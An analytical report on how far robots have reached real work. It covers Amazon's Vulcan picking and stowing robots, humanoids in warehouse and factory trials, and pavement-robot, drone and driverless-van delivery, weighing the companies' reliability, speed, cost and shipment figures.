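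These failures also reduce the labour the robot saves. One person feeds three robot stations, which together stow 672 items an hour, 2.8 times as many as one person stowing by hand. At the same failure rate, the three stations drop or damage about 31 items an hour. If each took a minute to sort out, that would take half of another person's time, and output per worker would fall to 1.8 times the manual rate. Counting maintenance staff would reduce it further.

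However, part of the robot's value is in helping people work faster. People are slowest when they crouch for the bottom bins or climb a stepladder for the top ones. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people would stow 4.5% faster on the rest, or about 11 more items an hour each. Amazon plans to give the robots most of the work on the highest and lowest shelves, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*. People would keep the middle shelves, the most densely packed bins and awkward items such as containers of liquid.

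### Picking, and what happens to the rest

Vulcan Pick does the reverse job, taking a particular item from a pod to fill a customer's order. It grips with suction and uses force sensors mainly to detect abnormal contact and control its movements. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports on a trial of the robot in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025.

The robot accepts items of up to 2.27 kg. Before a pod goes to the robot, software examines photographs of its bins and checks that:

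- it can recognise the item
- nothing is blocking the item
- there is room to lift the item over the lip of the bin and past the metal frame
- the item has a surface that a suction cup can hold.

Requests that fail any of these checks go to people. This filter cut the robot's failures to plan a pick from more than 60% of the requests it received to less than 20%.

From January to March 2025, the robot received 6,561 requests. It rejected 19.4% of them, nearly always after opening the bands and finding that it couldn't identify the item or reach it safely. It tried to take the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of requests. The designers say the system handles up to 80% of customer requests. A warehouse manager planning staffing needs to know the share of all customer requests the robot would fill, which is about 57% if it receives 80% of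 them and completes 71.5% of those.

Most failures were mild. In about two-thirds of them the item stayed in the bin, and in about a quarter the robot pulled out a neighbouring item as well, often by dragging it along. Only seven failures involved damage. The robot takes ten pictures a second while it works, so it can adjust when an item moves. These adjustments raised the success rate from 86% to 91%, which eliminated about a third of the failures.

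When the robot gives up, the software releases the pod and reassigns the request to a manual station, and a mobile robot takes the pod there. The order still gets filled, but the pod makes an extra trip. Park and colleagues warn that many such trips could cause congestion, so a failure at one station can slow work elsewhere.

The robot ran for about six hours each weekday, so 6,561 requests in three months comes to about 17 an hour. Its top speed was higher, since it probably spent much of the time waiting for work or for repairs. But even a six-month trial in a live warehouse can involve a low volume of work.

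These results are well below the reliability of over 99% that roboticists quoted to Rivière and Denain, who place this kind of picking in production deployment partly because of Vulcan. The roboticists may have been thinking of newer versions or simpler robots, or they may have counted only serious failures, since 99.8% of Vulcan's stowing attempts caused no damage. Amazon's figures for early 2025 do not meet the 99% standard in the task description, so "pilot deployment" fits that period better.

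### Expansion, delay and cancellation

The first 500,000 stows by Amazon's Vulcan stowing robots equal about 19 minutes of work by all of the company's stowing staff. The pilot used six robots in Spokane, Washington, and Amazon planned to add 30 there next. It intended to deploy thousands worldwide, according to The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch*.

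Fortune (2025) reported in May that further rollouts of Vulcan in the United States and Germany would come in 2026, followed by a global one. In October 2026 Dresser expected Vulcan's use to expand in 2027. The programme may have slipped by about a year, or the global stage may begin in 2027. Amazon expects its total number of robot arms, of all types, to more than double during 2026.

Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, in October 2025 (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*). According to an update to the announcement, the company was no longer using Blue Jay by 25 February 2026, although the underlying technology would continue to support employees. A forecaster who counted launches would have recorded a success and might have missed the cancellation.

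Companies can also stop using robots that work, for commercial reasons. The Canadian grocer Sobeys decided to shut a warehouse that used robots from Ocado, a British company whose machines store and retrieve groceries in large grids. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter* links the decision to weak growth. A highly automated warehouse needs a steady flow of orders to justify its large fixed costs, whereas a manual one can cut shifts when demand falls.

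### Humanoids in the warehouse

Tye Brady, Amazon's chief robotics technologist, argues that robot design should start from the problem and the function. "It kind of gets it backwards if you start with form," he said in an interview that SpaceDaily published in November 2025. Vulcan follows this approach. Where a person would use two hands, it uses one arm for the bands, along with a plank and belts. People are still faster at moving things around inside a bin, but Vulcan nearly matches their overall pace because its machines work in parallel.

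Among warehouse jobs, humanoids have come closest to human speed in parcel sorting. In the hour-long video that Rivière and Denain assessed, Figure's robot turned packages so a scanner could read their barcodes. It handled cardboard boxes quickly and roughly, but moved plastic packages gently and spread them flat. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot recovered from its mistakes without long stoppages.

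If the intern in the May 2026 contest was typical, Figure's robots had gone from about a quarter of a worker's speed to nearly matching it, a larger gain than the sprinters made in a year. Handling can therefore improve as fast as running when the task is narrow and a company practises it intensively. A buyer would also need to know whether accuracy had improved, because at the May pace of 2.83 seconds a package, 95% accuracy would mean about 64 errors an hour.

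The Beijing company Robotera gave its humanoid the same job in Guangzhou, turning parcels label-side up and dropping them into the right slots. Robotera told reporters that the robot had officially started work, at more than 85% of human efficiency and up to 1,200 parcels an hour, according to Qianjiang Evening News. That maximum is close to the 1,290 an hour Figure's intern averaged over ten hours, but the robot's average over a shift would be a fairer comparison. Robotera's figures also don't include an error rate.

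Moving totes takes less dexterity, because every tote has the same shape. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 of them for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). The source is a market-research blog, so the figure warrants some caution. The contract is still useful evidence, because a paying customer has more reason than a livestream audience to care about results.

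GXO has also worked since 2024 with Apptronik, the American company that makes the Apollo humanoid. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they agreed on a plan for up to 1,000 Apollos over four years. Expanded trials of picking, packing, sorting and moving totes begin in 2027. The first deployment would follow in North America late that year, only if the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations.

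The 1,000 robots are therefore a conditional maximum, and a forecaster shouldn't count them as an order. Even all 1,000 would equal only about a thousandth of Amazon's current fleet. More generally, the consultancy Gartner forecasts that fewer than 100 companies will take humanoids beyond a proof of concept, according to Warehouse Automation.

### Why picking came before other handling work

Warehouse operators can change the building to suit the robot. Vulcan Pick has a conveyor that rises to just below each bin, so the arm only has to pull the item out and let go. The conveyor also catches many of the items that fall. Two picking arms share a station, which halves the speed each one needs and leaves more time for difficult items. Mobile robots already brought the shelves to fixed stations, so neither Vulcan system had to move around the warehouse.

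The existing building also made some things harder for the arm. Amazon distributes products almost randomly among its pods so that two stations rarely need the same pod at once. This works well for people and mobile robots, but the arm faces a different jumble every time. Stretch's task is easier because the cardboard boxes in a trailer are all the same general kind of object.

A warehouse robot can be useful even if it can't handle every item. If it can pick 60% of the stock, software can send it those items and give the rest to people. A household robot that can do only 60% of the steps in cooking dinner is much less useful, because someone has to stand in the kitchen and do the others. Dividing the work lets a warehouse start using a robot early and have it handle more items later. Park and colleagues plan to relax their eligibility checks as the system improves.

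Most mistakes also do little harm. A missed pick leaves the item where it was, and a dropped T-shirt is usually still fit to sell. A dropped jar of sauce is worse because someone has to clean it up, which is one reason to keep fragile goods and liquids away from the robot. Restricting what a delivery robot carries would not limit the harm in the same way if it misjudged a road crossing.

### What company figures leave out

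When Amazon launched Vulcan in 2025, it said robots played a role in 75% of its customer orders. An order counts even if a robot only carried the shelf and a person did everything else, so the figure shows how widely Amazon uses robots but is a poor measure of how much handling they do. Growth in the total fleet is also a poor measure of handling, because Amazon could add 10,000 shelf carriers without adding any robot arms.

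Running totals often omit the hours needed to work out a rate. If one Digit had moved 100,000 totes in 2,000 hours, it would have averaged 50 an hour. If five had each worked 2,000 hours to move them, the average would be ten an hour per robot. Totals also omit how often someone had to restart a robot or pick up a tote. A forecaster needs the number of robots, their working hours and the number of interventions to compare such a total with a person's output.

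The effects on staff are also easy to miss. Dresser told The Boston Globe that Vulcan might reduce the number of people loading pods but would create maintenance jobs. Any calculation of labour saved should include those jobs. Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News*, argues that the robots are also putting pressure on the workers who remain. If robots take the easy items and leave people the heavy, hidden and fragile ones, people may work more slowly without putting in less effort. The robots would then look better compared with people, even if they had not improved.

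## Last-mile delivery: pavement robots, drones and driverless vans

Last-mile delivery takes an order from a shop, restaurant or local depot to the customer. Wheeled robots and drones have made more than 12 million such deliveries with almost no manipulation, because people do most of the handling at both ends.

### One delivery, step by step

The table divides a typical meal delivery by pavement robot into six steps.

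| Step | Does a fixed-course test resemble it? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | No | Restaurant or shop staff |
| Travelling along the pavement | Mostly, apart from pedestrians, roadworks and snow | The robot, on a mapped route |
| Crossing roads | Partly: the map shows the crossing but not the traffic | The robot, sometimes with remote help |
| Finding the address | Hardly: a map pin may be on the wrong side of the building | The robot gets close, and the customer finds it |
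| Stairs, lifts and locked doors | Only the stairs, which resemble an obstacle race | The customer |
| Handover | No | The customer lifts out the food |

Sacra's *Coco*, a summary of an interview with two executives of the delivery company Coco Robotics, explains that merchants load the robots just as they would hand an order to a driver. The company gets this labour free because a cook has to give the bag to somebody anyway, and most customers will walk to the street to collect a meal.

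Road crossings are the most dangerous step. Starship Technologies, which has the largest fleet of pavement robots, had made about 200 million road crossings and ten million deliveries by April 2026, according to Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries*. That is about 20 crossings per delivery, presumably including the trip back. For trouble at a crossing to affect no more than one delivery in 1,000, robots would have to complete 99.995% of crossings without trouble. The fleet makes 125,000 crossings a day, so one collision per million crossings would mean a collision every eight days.

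### Starship: from campuses to city streets

Starship Technologies lists 7.1 million completed deliveries by the end of 2024 and 9.6 million by the end of 2025. Its robots therefore made about 2.5 million deliveries in 2025, nearly twice the 1.3 million made in 2024. In June 2026 the company reported more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries (Starship Technologies, 2026).

The same announcement ended Starship's service on American university campuses, which had begun in 2018. The company is moving more than 1,200 campus robots to grocery delivery in European and American cities. Chief executive Ahti Heinla said that closed, controlled campuses had been the right place to start, and that the robots could now work reliably on open streets. The company says its robots already make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland. Starship left campuses because it expected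 more from grocery delivery, so a tally of closures alone would misclassify the decision as a failure.

Starship says a robot delivery costs $3–4 less than a courier delivery. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) also gives a long-term target of about $1 per delivery. The saving alone doesn't show how close Starship is to that target, because courier costs vary a lot between cities.

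The company also says its robots operate at "Level 4" without active human supervision. Level 4 is a car industry term for a vehicle that drives itself within a set area and under set conditions, with nobody ready to take over immediately. The company could still use staff to answer calls for help or collect robots that break down.

### Serve: 2,000 robots, 792 at work

Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, publishes the most useful accounts because it is listed on the stock market. *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026) reports that the company had about 2,050 robots and operated in 44 cities in 14 US states at the end of March 2026. But an average of only 792 robots a day, fewer than 40% of the March fleet, made deliveries from April to June, down from 812 in the previous quarter (Serve Robotics, 2026). Even that average includes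 indoor robots from a hospital-robot company that Serve bought in 2026.

Those 792 robots were available for deliveries for an average of 12.4 hours a day, or about 893,000 robot-hours over the quarter. Serve had direct costs of $12.0 million and revenue of $3.2 million, or about $13.50 in costs and $3.60 in revenue for each hour a robot was available, although the totals also include software and hospital work. Nearly half of the food-delivery revenue came from advertising on the robots.

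Serve Robotics had too few orders in 2026. In November 2025, Serve Robotics (2025) projected that revenue would grow tenfold the next year, and by July analysts expected $26 million. In August the company cut its forecast to $9–10 million because it was getting fewer orders through Uber Eats. Carscoops' *Grubhub And DoorDash Are Taking The Delivery Robots Uber Didn't Want* (2026) reports that Uber sold its entire stake that month after the two companies clashed over how to deploy the robots. Serve's chief executive blamed changes in the partnership, not weak demand, according to 中财网's *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (2026). Revenue fell to $2.83 million in the third quarter, according to Sanders's *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS* (2026).

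Poor reliability doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. Rallies' *Serve Robotics' Q4 Revenue Jumps 400% to $0.9M*, an investment site's summary, gives a completion rate of 99.8%. If that is right, one order in 500 failed to arrive. But a delivery can count as complete even if a remote operator had to rescue the robot, so the completion rate is a poor guide to how often operators intervene.

### Coco and the cost of supervision

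Coco, another Californian company, started with people driving its robots remotely. In February 2026 it launched a new model, Coco 2, which it described as a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy" (Coco Robotics, 2026).

Driverless delivery robots still need staff. Coco says that every ten robots create about one full-time job, in work such as monitoring, charging and repairs (Plant Automation Technology, *Coco Robotics brings autonomous delivery*). In Britain, Coco has hired another company, Tyred, to swap batteries, clean the robots, store them overnight and go out to emergencies (Musa, 2026, *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*).

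The staff cost of each delivery is roughly

*w* / (*n* × *d*),

where *w* is the cost of one worker per day, *n* is the number of robots per worker and *d* is the number of deliveries each robot makes per day. Suppose a worker costs $200 a day and looks after ten robots. If each robot makes two deliveries, the staff cost is $10 per delivery, which is probably more than the customer will pay. With ten deliveries it falls to $2. Better autonomy raises *n*, but more orders in the same neighbourhood raise *d* and save just as much.

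According to Sacra, Coco's executives say the company already made money on each delivery, even with remote operators. If so, remote driving is affordable where orders are dense enough. However, the company still needs more operators as it grows.

Coco has grown more slowly than it planned. In June 2025 it had made more than 500,000 deliveries and was aiming for 10,000 vehicles by 2026 (Rogerson, 2025, *Coco raises $80m to expand autonomous delivery*). By November 2026 it had built just over a tenth of that number. On 31 August 2026 several Coco robots blocked a pavement in Chicago when an error made them all change route at once as they left their station (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*). A robot can't learn to avoid this kind of failure by practising alone on a course.

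### Drones

Drones fly over pedestrians, kerbs and traffic, and practitioners told Rivière and Denain that drones are highly reliable. The Californian company Zipline had made 2.5 million deliveries by July 2026, according to *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026). The Robot Report gave a total of 1.45 million in 2025. If the counts are about a year apart, Zipline averaged about 2,900 deliveries a day over that period.

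In August 2026 Uber and Zipline announced a target of a million drone deliveries a day. The first Uber Eats flights were due later that year, according to *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership* (Chen, 2026). *Uber wants a million autonomous drone deliveries a day* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the deadline as the end of 2029. Deliveries would have to double about every five months for three and a half years to reach the target from 2,900 a day.

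Zipline raised $1.5 billion in November at a valuation of $21.5 billion, according to STAT Times' *Zipline raises $1.5bn to expand US drone delivery network* (2026), so it can afford more aircraft. But Popular AI argues that flying is no longer the hardest part, because each delivery ends in somebody's garden, driveway or shared courtyard. Zipline's home-delivery drone hovers high above the house and lowers a small container on a cable. It doesn't have to land, but it still needs a clear patch of ground, which a person in a fourth-floor flat may not have. A small service can choose suburbs with large gardens, as many early ones have, but a service making a million deliveries a day would have to reach many addresses that are less convenient.

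Wing, the drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, delivers for DoorDash in Charlotte, North Carolina. Rivière and Denain put drone delivery at the pilot stage in February 2026 because Wing, Zipline and their rivals all operated only in small zones.

Amazon's delivery drones show what can go wrong outside a race course. In January 2025, more than 11 years after announcing its plans, Amazon suspended the service because two drones had crashed in light rain at a test site in Oregon. Because of false altitude readings, their software had registered them as already on the ground and stopped the propellers. Flights resumed that spring. In October, two of the company's drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona, which led to another, shorter pause. A racing drone with a map of every gate does not have to avoid new obstacles such as cranes.

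### Driverless vans and the walk to the door

In China, companies such as Neolix and Zelos make small driverless vans with no cab, and each had thousands on the road by late 2025. Most carry parcels from a sorting depot to a neighbourhood delivery station, which saves couriers that drive. A courier then unloads the parcels and takes them to the door. Each van repeats the same few routes every day, so its work is more structured than meal delivery.

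Robots with legs might cover those metres. In 2019 Ford showed Agility's humanoid, Digit, unfolding from the back of a van and carrying a parcel to a house. Seven years later, Digit's best-documented paid work is moving totes in warehouses, where there are no garden gates, dogs or wet steps. In 2025 the American parcel company Veho began testing a robot in Austin, Texas, made by the Swiss company Rivr. It has four legs with wheels at the ends, so it can roll along a path and climb the steps to a porch. Rivière and Denain report that four-legged robots have also delivered meals for Just Eat in Britain, and that some models can reach 15 km/h.

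Whether such a robot saves money depends on what the driver does while it works. Suppose a driver makes 150 stops a day and spends a minute at each one walking to the door and back. A robot that took over the walking could save up to two and a half hours. But if it needed two minutes per stop and the driver had to wait for it, the round would take two and a half hours longer. The robot would have to match the driver's pace, or deliver one parcel while the driver delivered another. In a driverless van, the robot wouldn't keep a driver waiting, but it would also have to find the right parcel and get it out.

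### Scout and Roxo

Two large American companies gave up on pavement robots in October 2022. One was Amazon, which had been testing Scout, a six-wheeled robot about the size of a picnic cooler, since 2019, at first with an employee walking beside it. Amazon ended the field tests because feedback showed that parts of the programme were not meeting customers' needs.

FedEx also introduced its robot, Roxo, in 2019. Roxo's base came from a stair-climbing wheelchair, and it could climb kerbs and steps that would stop Scout. FedEx ended the programme while cutting costs because the robot would not produce enough value in the near term. The ability to climb steps was evidently not enough to make Roxo worth keeping, and neither company blamed a lack of speed.

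These closures are weak evidence about whether the technology works, since Starship's robots were making paid deliveries throughout. They are better evidence about Amazon and FedEx, whose vans already passed most of their customers' homes. A van on a full round can deliver one more parcel very cheaply. A restaurant meal usually needs its own trip within half an hour, so a robot delivering meals replaces a much more expensive journey.

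### Why navigation reached customers first

Navigation involves few of the contact forces that make handling hard to simulate. Delivery companies could also sell a useful service while people did all the grasping, whereas a company making picking arms has to solve grasping before it can sell anything.

Delivery robots can also usually stop when their software can't determine what to do next. A robot that meets a blocked pavement can wait a minute for a remote operator, and the customer may never notice. A robot arm has only a fraction of a second to react when a jar starts to slip. But stopping is not always safe, because a wheeled robot may be in the middle of a road, and a drone will fall if it stops its motors.

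### Why the zones stay small

According to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026), Coco's robots need only about a week to map a new city's pavements, ramps and obstacles. Mapping is therefore not the main obstacle to wider service.

Staff and orders are harder to spread out. A worker who has to swap batteries and rescue stuck robots can cover a neighbourhood but not a whole city. Serve has put about 500 robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods, an average of 12 or 13 in each. In Miami it is trying a small depot where staff can charge, repair and dispatch robots. Deliveroo, which launched Coco's robots at Canary Wharf in London in October 2026, plans to build up merchants, customers and robots within tight zones before it expands outwards (Browning, 2026, *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*). Some of this caution would make business sense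 even if the robots never got stuck.

Lack of permission can stop a delivery service, however well it works. In 2017 San Francisco limited each company to three pavement robots and the whole city to nine. It also required a person to accompany each robot, which removed any saving in labour. American drone companies have needed federal approval to fly beyond an operator's sight. Jones notes that residents have vandalised delivery robots and signed petitions against them. Some cities are now exploring arrangements in which operators share data or pay towards better pavements, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). Such deals could open more streets to robots, but a fee would add to the cost of each delivery.

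Weather is a more physical limit. Coco designed its new model for snow and ice, but after a blizzard in New York, Jones pointed out that the robot would need legs to climb the mounds of snow on the pavements. Skills from an obstacle race could help here, but a company would have to decide whether a few snowy weeks justify the cost of legs and a shorter battery life for the rest of the year.

### Was speed ever the limit?

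Starship's robots travelled about 6 million km in 2025. Divided among 3,000 robots, that is 5.5 km a day each, or about 47 minutes of driving at the 7 km/h that Rivière and Denain give for wheeled robots. The fleet was smaller for part of the year, but even 1,500 robots would have driven for only about an hour and a half a day each. The robots spend most of the day stationary, for example charging or waiting for an order, so driving faster would mostly have lengthened their waits.

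A faster robot would make a little more difference to customers. The average delivery involved 2.4 km of travel. If half of that was the outward trip, the robot took about ten minutes to reach the customer at 7 km/h. At 25 km/h, the pace of the 2026 half-marathon winner, it would take about three. If the kitchen needs 15 minutes and loading and handover take another five, the customer's wait would fall from 30 minutes to 23.

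Greater speed lets a robot serve a larger area. In 15 minutes it can travel 1.75 km at 7 km/h and 5.25 km at three times that speed, which gives it up to nine times the area. This matters for hot food, and is one reason Deliveroo gives robots the short trips and riders the longer ones. But companies didn't need racing technology to go faster. Coco 2 can do 13 miles an hour (21 km/h) on wheels, though only on roads and in cycle lanes, where the law allows it. On a pavement, the same robot would have about 13 times as much energy in a collision at 25 km/h as at 7 km/h, so a city would have good reason to refuse the higher speed. Companies already have drones for trips that are too long even for robots on the road.

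## Factories: trials, output and orders

Factories worldwide had a record five million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), and installed more than 600,000 that year. Most are arms that repeat scripted motions, such as welding, and they are fast and precise because each part arrives in the same place.

People still far outnumber robots in factories. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* gives a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 people. Even Singapore, with 873, has about 11 people per robot. Many of those people do work that varies from one minute to the next, such as picking parts out of mixed containers, feeding machines, plugging in cables or handling cloth. Humanoid makers want their robots to do this work, and car, electronics and garment factories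 have begun testing them on it.

### Loading sheet metal at BMW

At BMW's Spartanburg plant, Figure's second-generation humanoid, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture. A conventional six-axis arm then welded the parts, according to Assembly Magazine. The humanoid therefore did a handling step between machines the plant already had.

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the trial lasted 11 months, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday once the robots were in full use. The robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. That averages about three parts per car and 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The running time is equivalent to one robot working 125 ten-hour shifts.

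The targets were 37 seconds to load the parts and 84 seconds for the whole task. If each cycle covered the three parts for one car, a robot that always met the 84-second target would load about 129 parts an hour. The actual average was 56% of that. The robot may have spent much of its running time waiting for the line, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean it was too slow.

The robots also had to succeed 99% of the time in each shift, which would allow about seven failures at 720 parts a shift. A third target covered interventions, but Figure's list of highlights has no intervention rate, so it doesn't show how much labour the robots saved.

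The list does include the distance walked, which was more than 200 miles (320 km) in about 1.2 million steps. That works out to an average of 0.26 km/h and about 13 steps per part. The winner of the 2026 half marathon ran almost 100 times as fast. The job required robots to take a few steps at a time and stay upright for months, and a higher top speed would have added almost nothing to their output.

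Figure has since retired that model. In June 2026 its successor, Figure 03, began a harder job at the same plant. It takes unsorted parts from large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, a task called sequencing. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this a "first demonstration". But Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* calls it BMW's first deployment of a humanoid in a logistics workflow, so a count of deployments based on headlines would have included a demonstration.

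BMW's Ulrich Wieland described this robot as slower than people. He also stressed how quickly development was moving, according to Carscoops' August article *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. The business case depends on how much slower the robot is, and "slower" could mean 10% or 80%.

### Trials at other factories

The table lists the BMW results alongside those from other factories. All the figures come from companies that make the robots or their software, except BMW's remark about speed.

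| Job | Extent of the trial | Speed | Success rate | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading sheet metal at BMW (Figure 02) | 1,250 hours over 11 months | 72 parts an hour | Target of 99% per shift | Robot maker |
| Sequencing parts at BMW (Figure 03) | Demonstration from June 2026 | Slower than workers | – | BMW |
| Picking and packing parts at Mercedes-Benz | Proof of concept | – | 96% | Model developer |
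| Moving totes at Schaeffler (Digit) | About 25,000 totes | – | About 98% | Robot maker |
| Moving tablets at Longcheer (Agibot) | Eight robots for six days | – | 100% at telling good products from bad | Robot maker |
| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts (PIABOT's G2) | One trial | Up to 1.4 times a worker's | – | Robot maker |
| Various factory tasks (UBTech's Walker S2) | – | 30–50% of a worker's productivity | – | Robot maker |
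| Feeding cloth to sewing machines (Aitu) | Trials at several garment makers | 20–30% of a worker's efficiency | 97% for one type of cloth | Robot maker |

The Mercedes-Benz result comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), which describes a humanoid running DeepMind's models on the carmaker's production lines. A 96% success rate is impressive for a general-purpose model, but it means one failure in 25. At the BMW trial's rate of 72 parts an hour, the robot would fail about 29 times in a ten-hour shift, compared with about seven times at a 99% success rate.

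The figure for Agility's Digit comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, summarised in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). Digit moved the totes at sites owned by Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts. If "operational accuracy" means the share of totes moved correctly, Digit failed to move about 500 correctly.

Humanoids are generally slower than people, and PIABOT's result is the clearest exception. A worker took about 18 seconds to tap the holes in each aluminium part, and Xinhua reports that the robot took as little as 12.9 seconds. At that pace it would finish 279 parts an hour, compared with the worker's 200. But 12.9 seconds is the robot's best time rather than its average, and the job suits a robot because the parts are rigid and identical.

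Cloth is much harder. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, compares handling it to picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little lets it slip. At a trade fair in May 2026, a reporter from the Chinese news outlet Tide News watched an Aitu prototype spend ten seconds just moving a piece of fabric to the table. The company says more than 98% of the sewing that follows meets its quality standard. Combined with the 97% success rate for separating the fabric, this means about 95% of attempts produce an acceptable piece and someone would have to deal with the other 5%, unless the robot can retry.

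Aitu's robots load cloth into sewing machines and presses but don't yet sew. Lou says they perform single processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

### Setting up and staying at work

In a June 2026 trial, eight Agibot robots loaded, unloaded and moved products on a tablet production line in Nanchang, China, around the clock for six days. If all eight ran throughout, they worked a total of 1,152 hours, nearly as many as Figure's robots did at BMW in 11 months. But a fault that appears after a few months of wear would not show up in a six-day trial, however many robots took part.

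China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes this run as "prototype validation", while an Agibot executive says the robots were doing actual production work. Both may be true, since a robot can do useful work while its maker is still testing it. On Epoch AI's scale, a short run on one real line fits "pilot deployment" better than "production deployment".

Agibot says its first workstation took about four months to set up, and copies took one or two weeks each. If so, even one team could add 20 identical workstations in 20 to 40 weeks. That would help factories with many similar stations. But a copied station already has a working program, so these times don't show that a robot can learn a different job in two weeks.

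Robots can also leave a factory without an announcement. A video of humanoids sorting and assembling parts at a Zeekr car factory in Ningbo drew worldwide attention in October 2025. When a Tide News reporter visited, the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment and would later return to the factory for more training. The reporter had asked several other manufacturers for a visit since the start of 2025, and each had declined, most often because the robots were back in the laboratory.

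Time in the laboratory is normal during development, and it doesn't mean the trials failed. But a robot that spends half its time there produces half the output that its factory results suggest. A buyer should ask how many hours the robot worked out of all the hours in the trial, including the weeks it was away.

Galbot, the maker of the pharmacy robot, announced successful tests on production lines at the battery maker CATL in March 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) cites the tests as evidence that the robots adapt quickly to new surroundings. Comparing these tests with the other trials would require knowing how many attempts the robots made, how many failed and how long each took.

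### What an order is worth

Companies often announce how many robots they hope to use, and some place orders, which can depend on conditions or take years to fill. Only some shipped robots end up doing paid work, and others may go to a laboratory or a stage. The hours robots spend on paid work are the best measure of what humanoids contribute to production.

Orders can far exceed sales, as Agility's accounts show. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that one customer has ordered more than $300 million worth of the next Digit model, for delivery over several years. Agility's 2025 sales were $1.8 million, less than a hundredth of that. Agility estimates that each robot will bring in $400,000 to $535,000 over five years. If the order covers five years of service per robot, it is for roughly 560 to 750 robots.

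Agility's Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites. About 32 full-time employees would work that many hours in one year, whereas Digit has been in commercial use for nearly three years. Some of Agility's income comes from employers that pay about $500,000 to join a programme that tests Digit in their own operations. These fees show serious interest, but they are for trials rather than routine production.

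The hourly cost of a rented robot depends heavily on how many hours it works. Agility plans to charge about $8,500 a month for Digit, plus $25,000 for installation. GeekWire reports that Digit can work up to 20 hours a day. At 20 hours a day for 25 days a month, the rent would come to $17 an hour. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, matching an hour of human work would cost $34 in rent. At the same speed, but with only one eight-hour shift on 22 days a month, it would cost about $97. A slow robot can therefore compete with workers' wages in a factory that runs day and night, but hardly in one that runs a single shift.

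### The BYD and Jack plans

Two of the largest plans in China date from the first half of 2026. Tide News reported in June that the carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 humanoids of its own design into its factories that year. Jack Technology, a maker of sewing equipment, had just finalised an order for 2,000 humanoids to sew clothes.

Shipment data suggest that BYD's target is out of reach. According to Counterpoint Research, the fifth-largest humanoid maker shipped 650 robots in the first half of 2026, and BYD was not in the top five. If the count includes robots that a company builds for itself, BYD had put fewer than 650 to use by the end of June and would have needed more than 19,000 in the second half to meet its target. Worldwide shipments from July to September were just over 16,000. If Counterpoint leaves out robots that makers build for their own use, numbers from BYD's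 factories would be needed to judge whether the target is realistic.

Jack's order is smaller but technically ambitious. Aitu regards a robot that can operate a sewing machine by itself as a long-term goal, and its chief executive expects that fully replacing garment workers will take at least ten years. Robots that only load cloth could still fill much of Jack's order. The useful evidence will be how many robots the garment factories accept and which jobs the robots do after the first few months.

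UBTech has more shipments to support its plans. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, mostly to industries such as carmaking and electronics. Management raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Even if all the first-half deliveries were Walkers, UBTech would need to ship four times as many in the second half to meet that target. At 30–50% of a worker's productivity, 5,000 Walkers would do the work of 1,500 to 2,500 people on shifts of the same length.

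Agibot told China Daily in July that it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. It had shipped 9,700 in the first half by Counterpoint's count. Counterpoint forecast just over 50,000 shipments for all makers together.

### How many humanoids shipped, and where they went

Humanoid robot shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint data in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Three research firms have estimated first-half shipments and where the robots went.

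| Research firm | Shipments, January to June 2026 | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | About 70% to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres; about 30% to real-world work |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | More than 60% to entertainment, research and data collection; 19% to service and guidance; 13% to manufacturing; 5% to warehousing and logistics |
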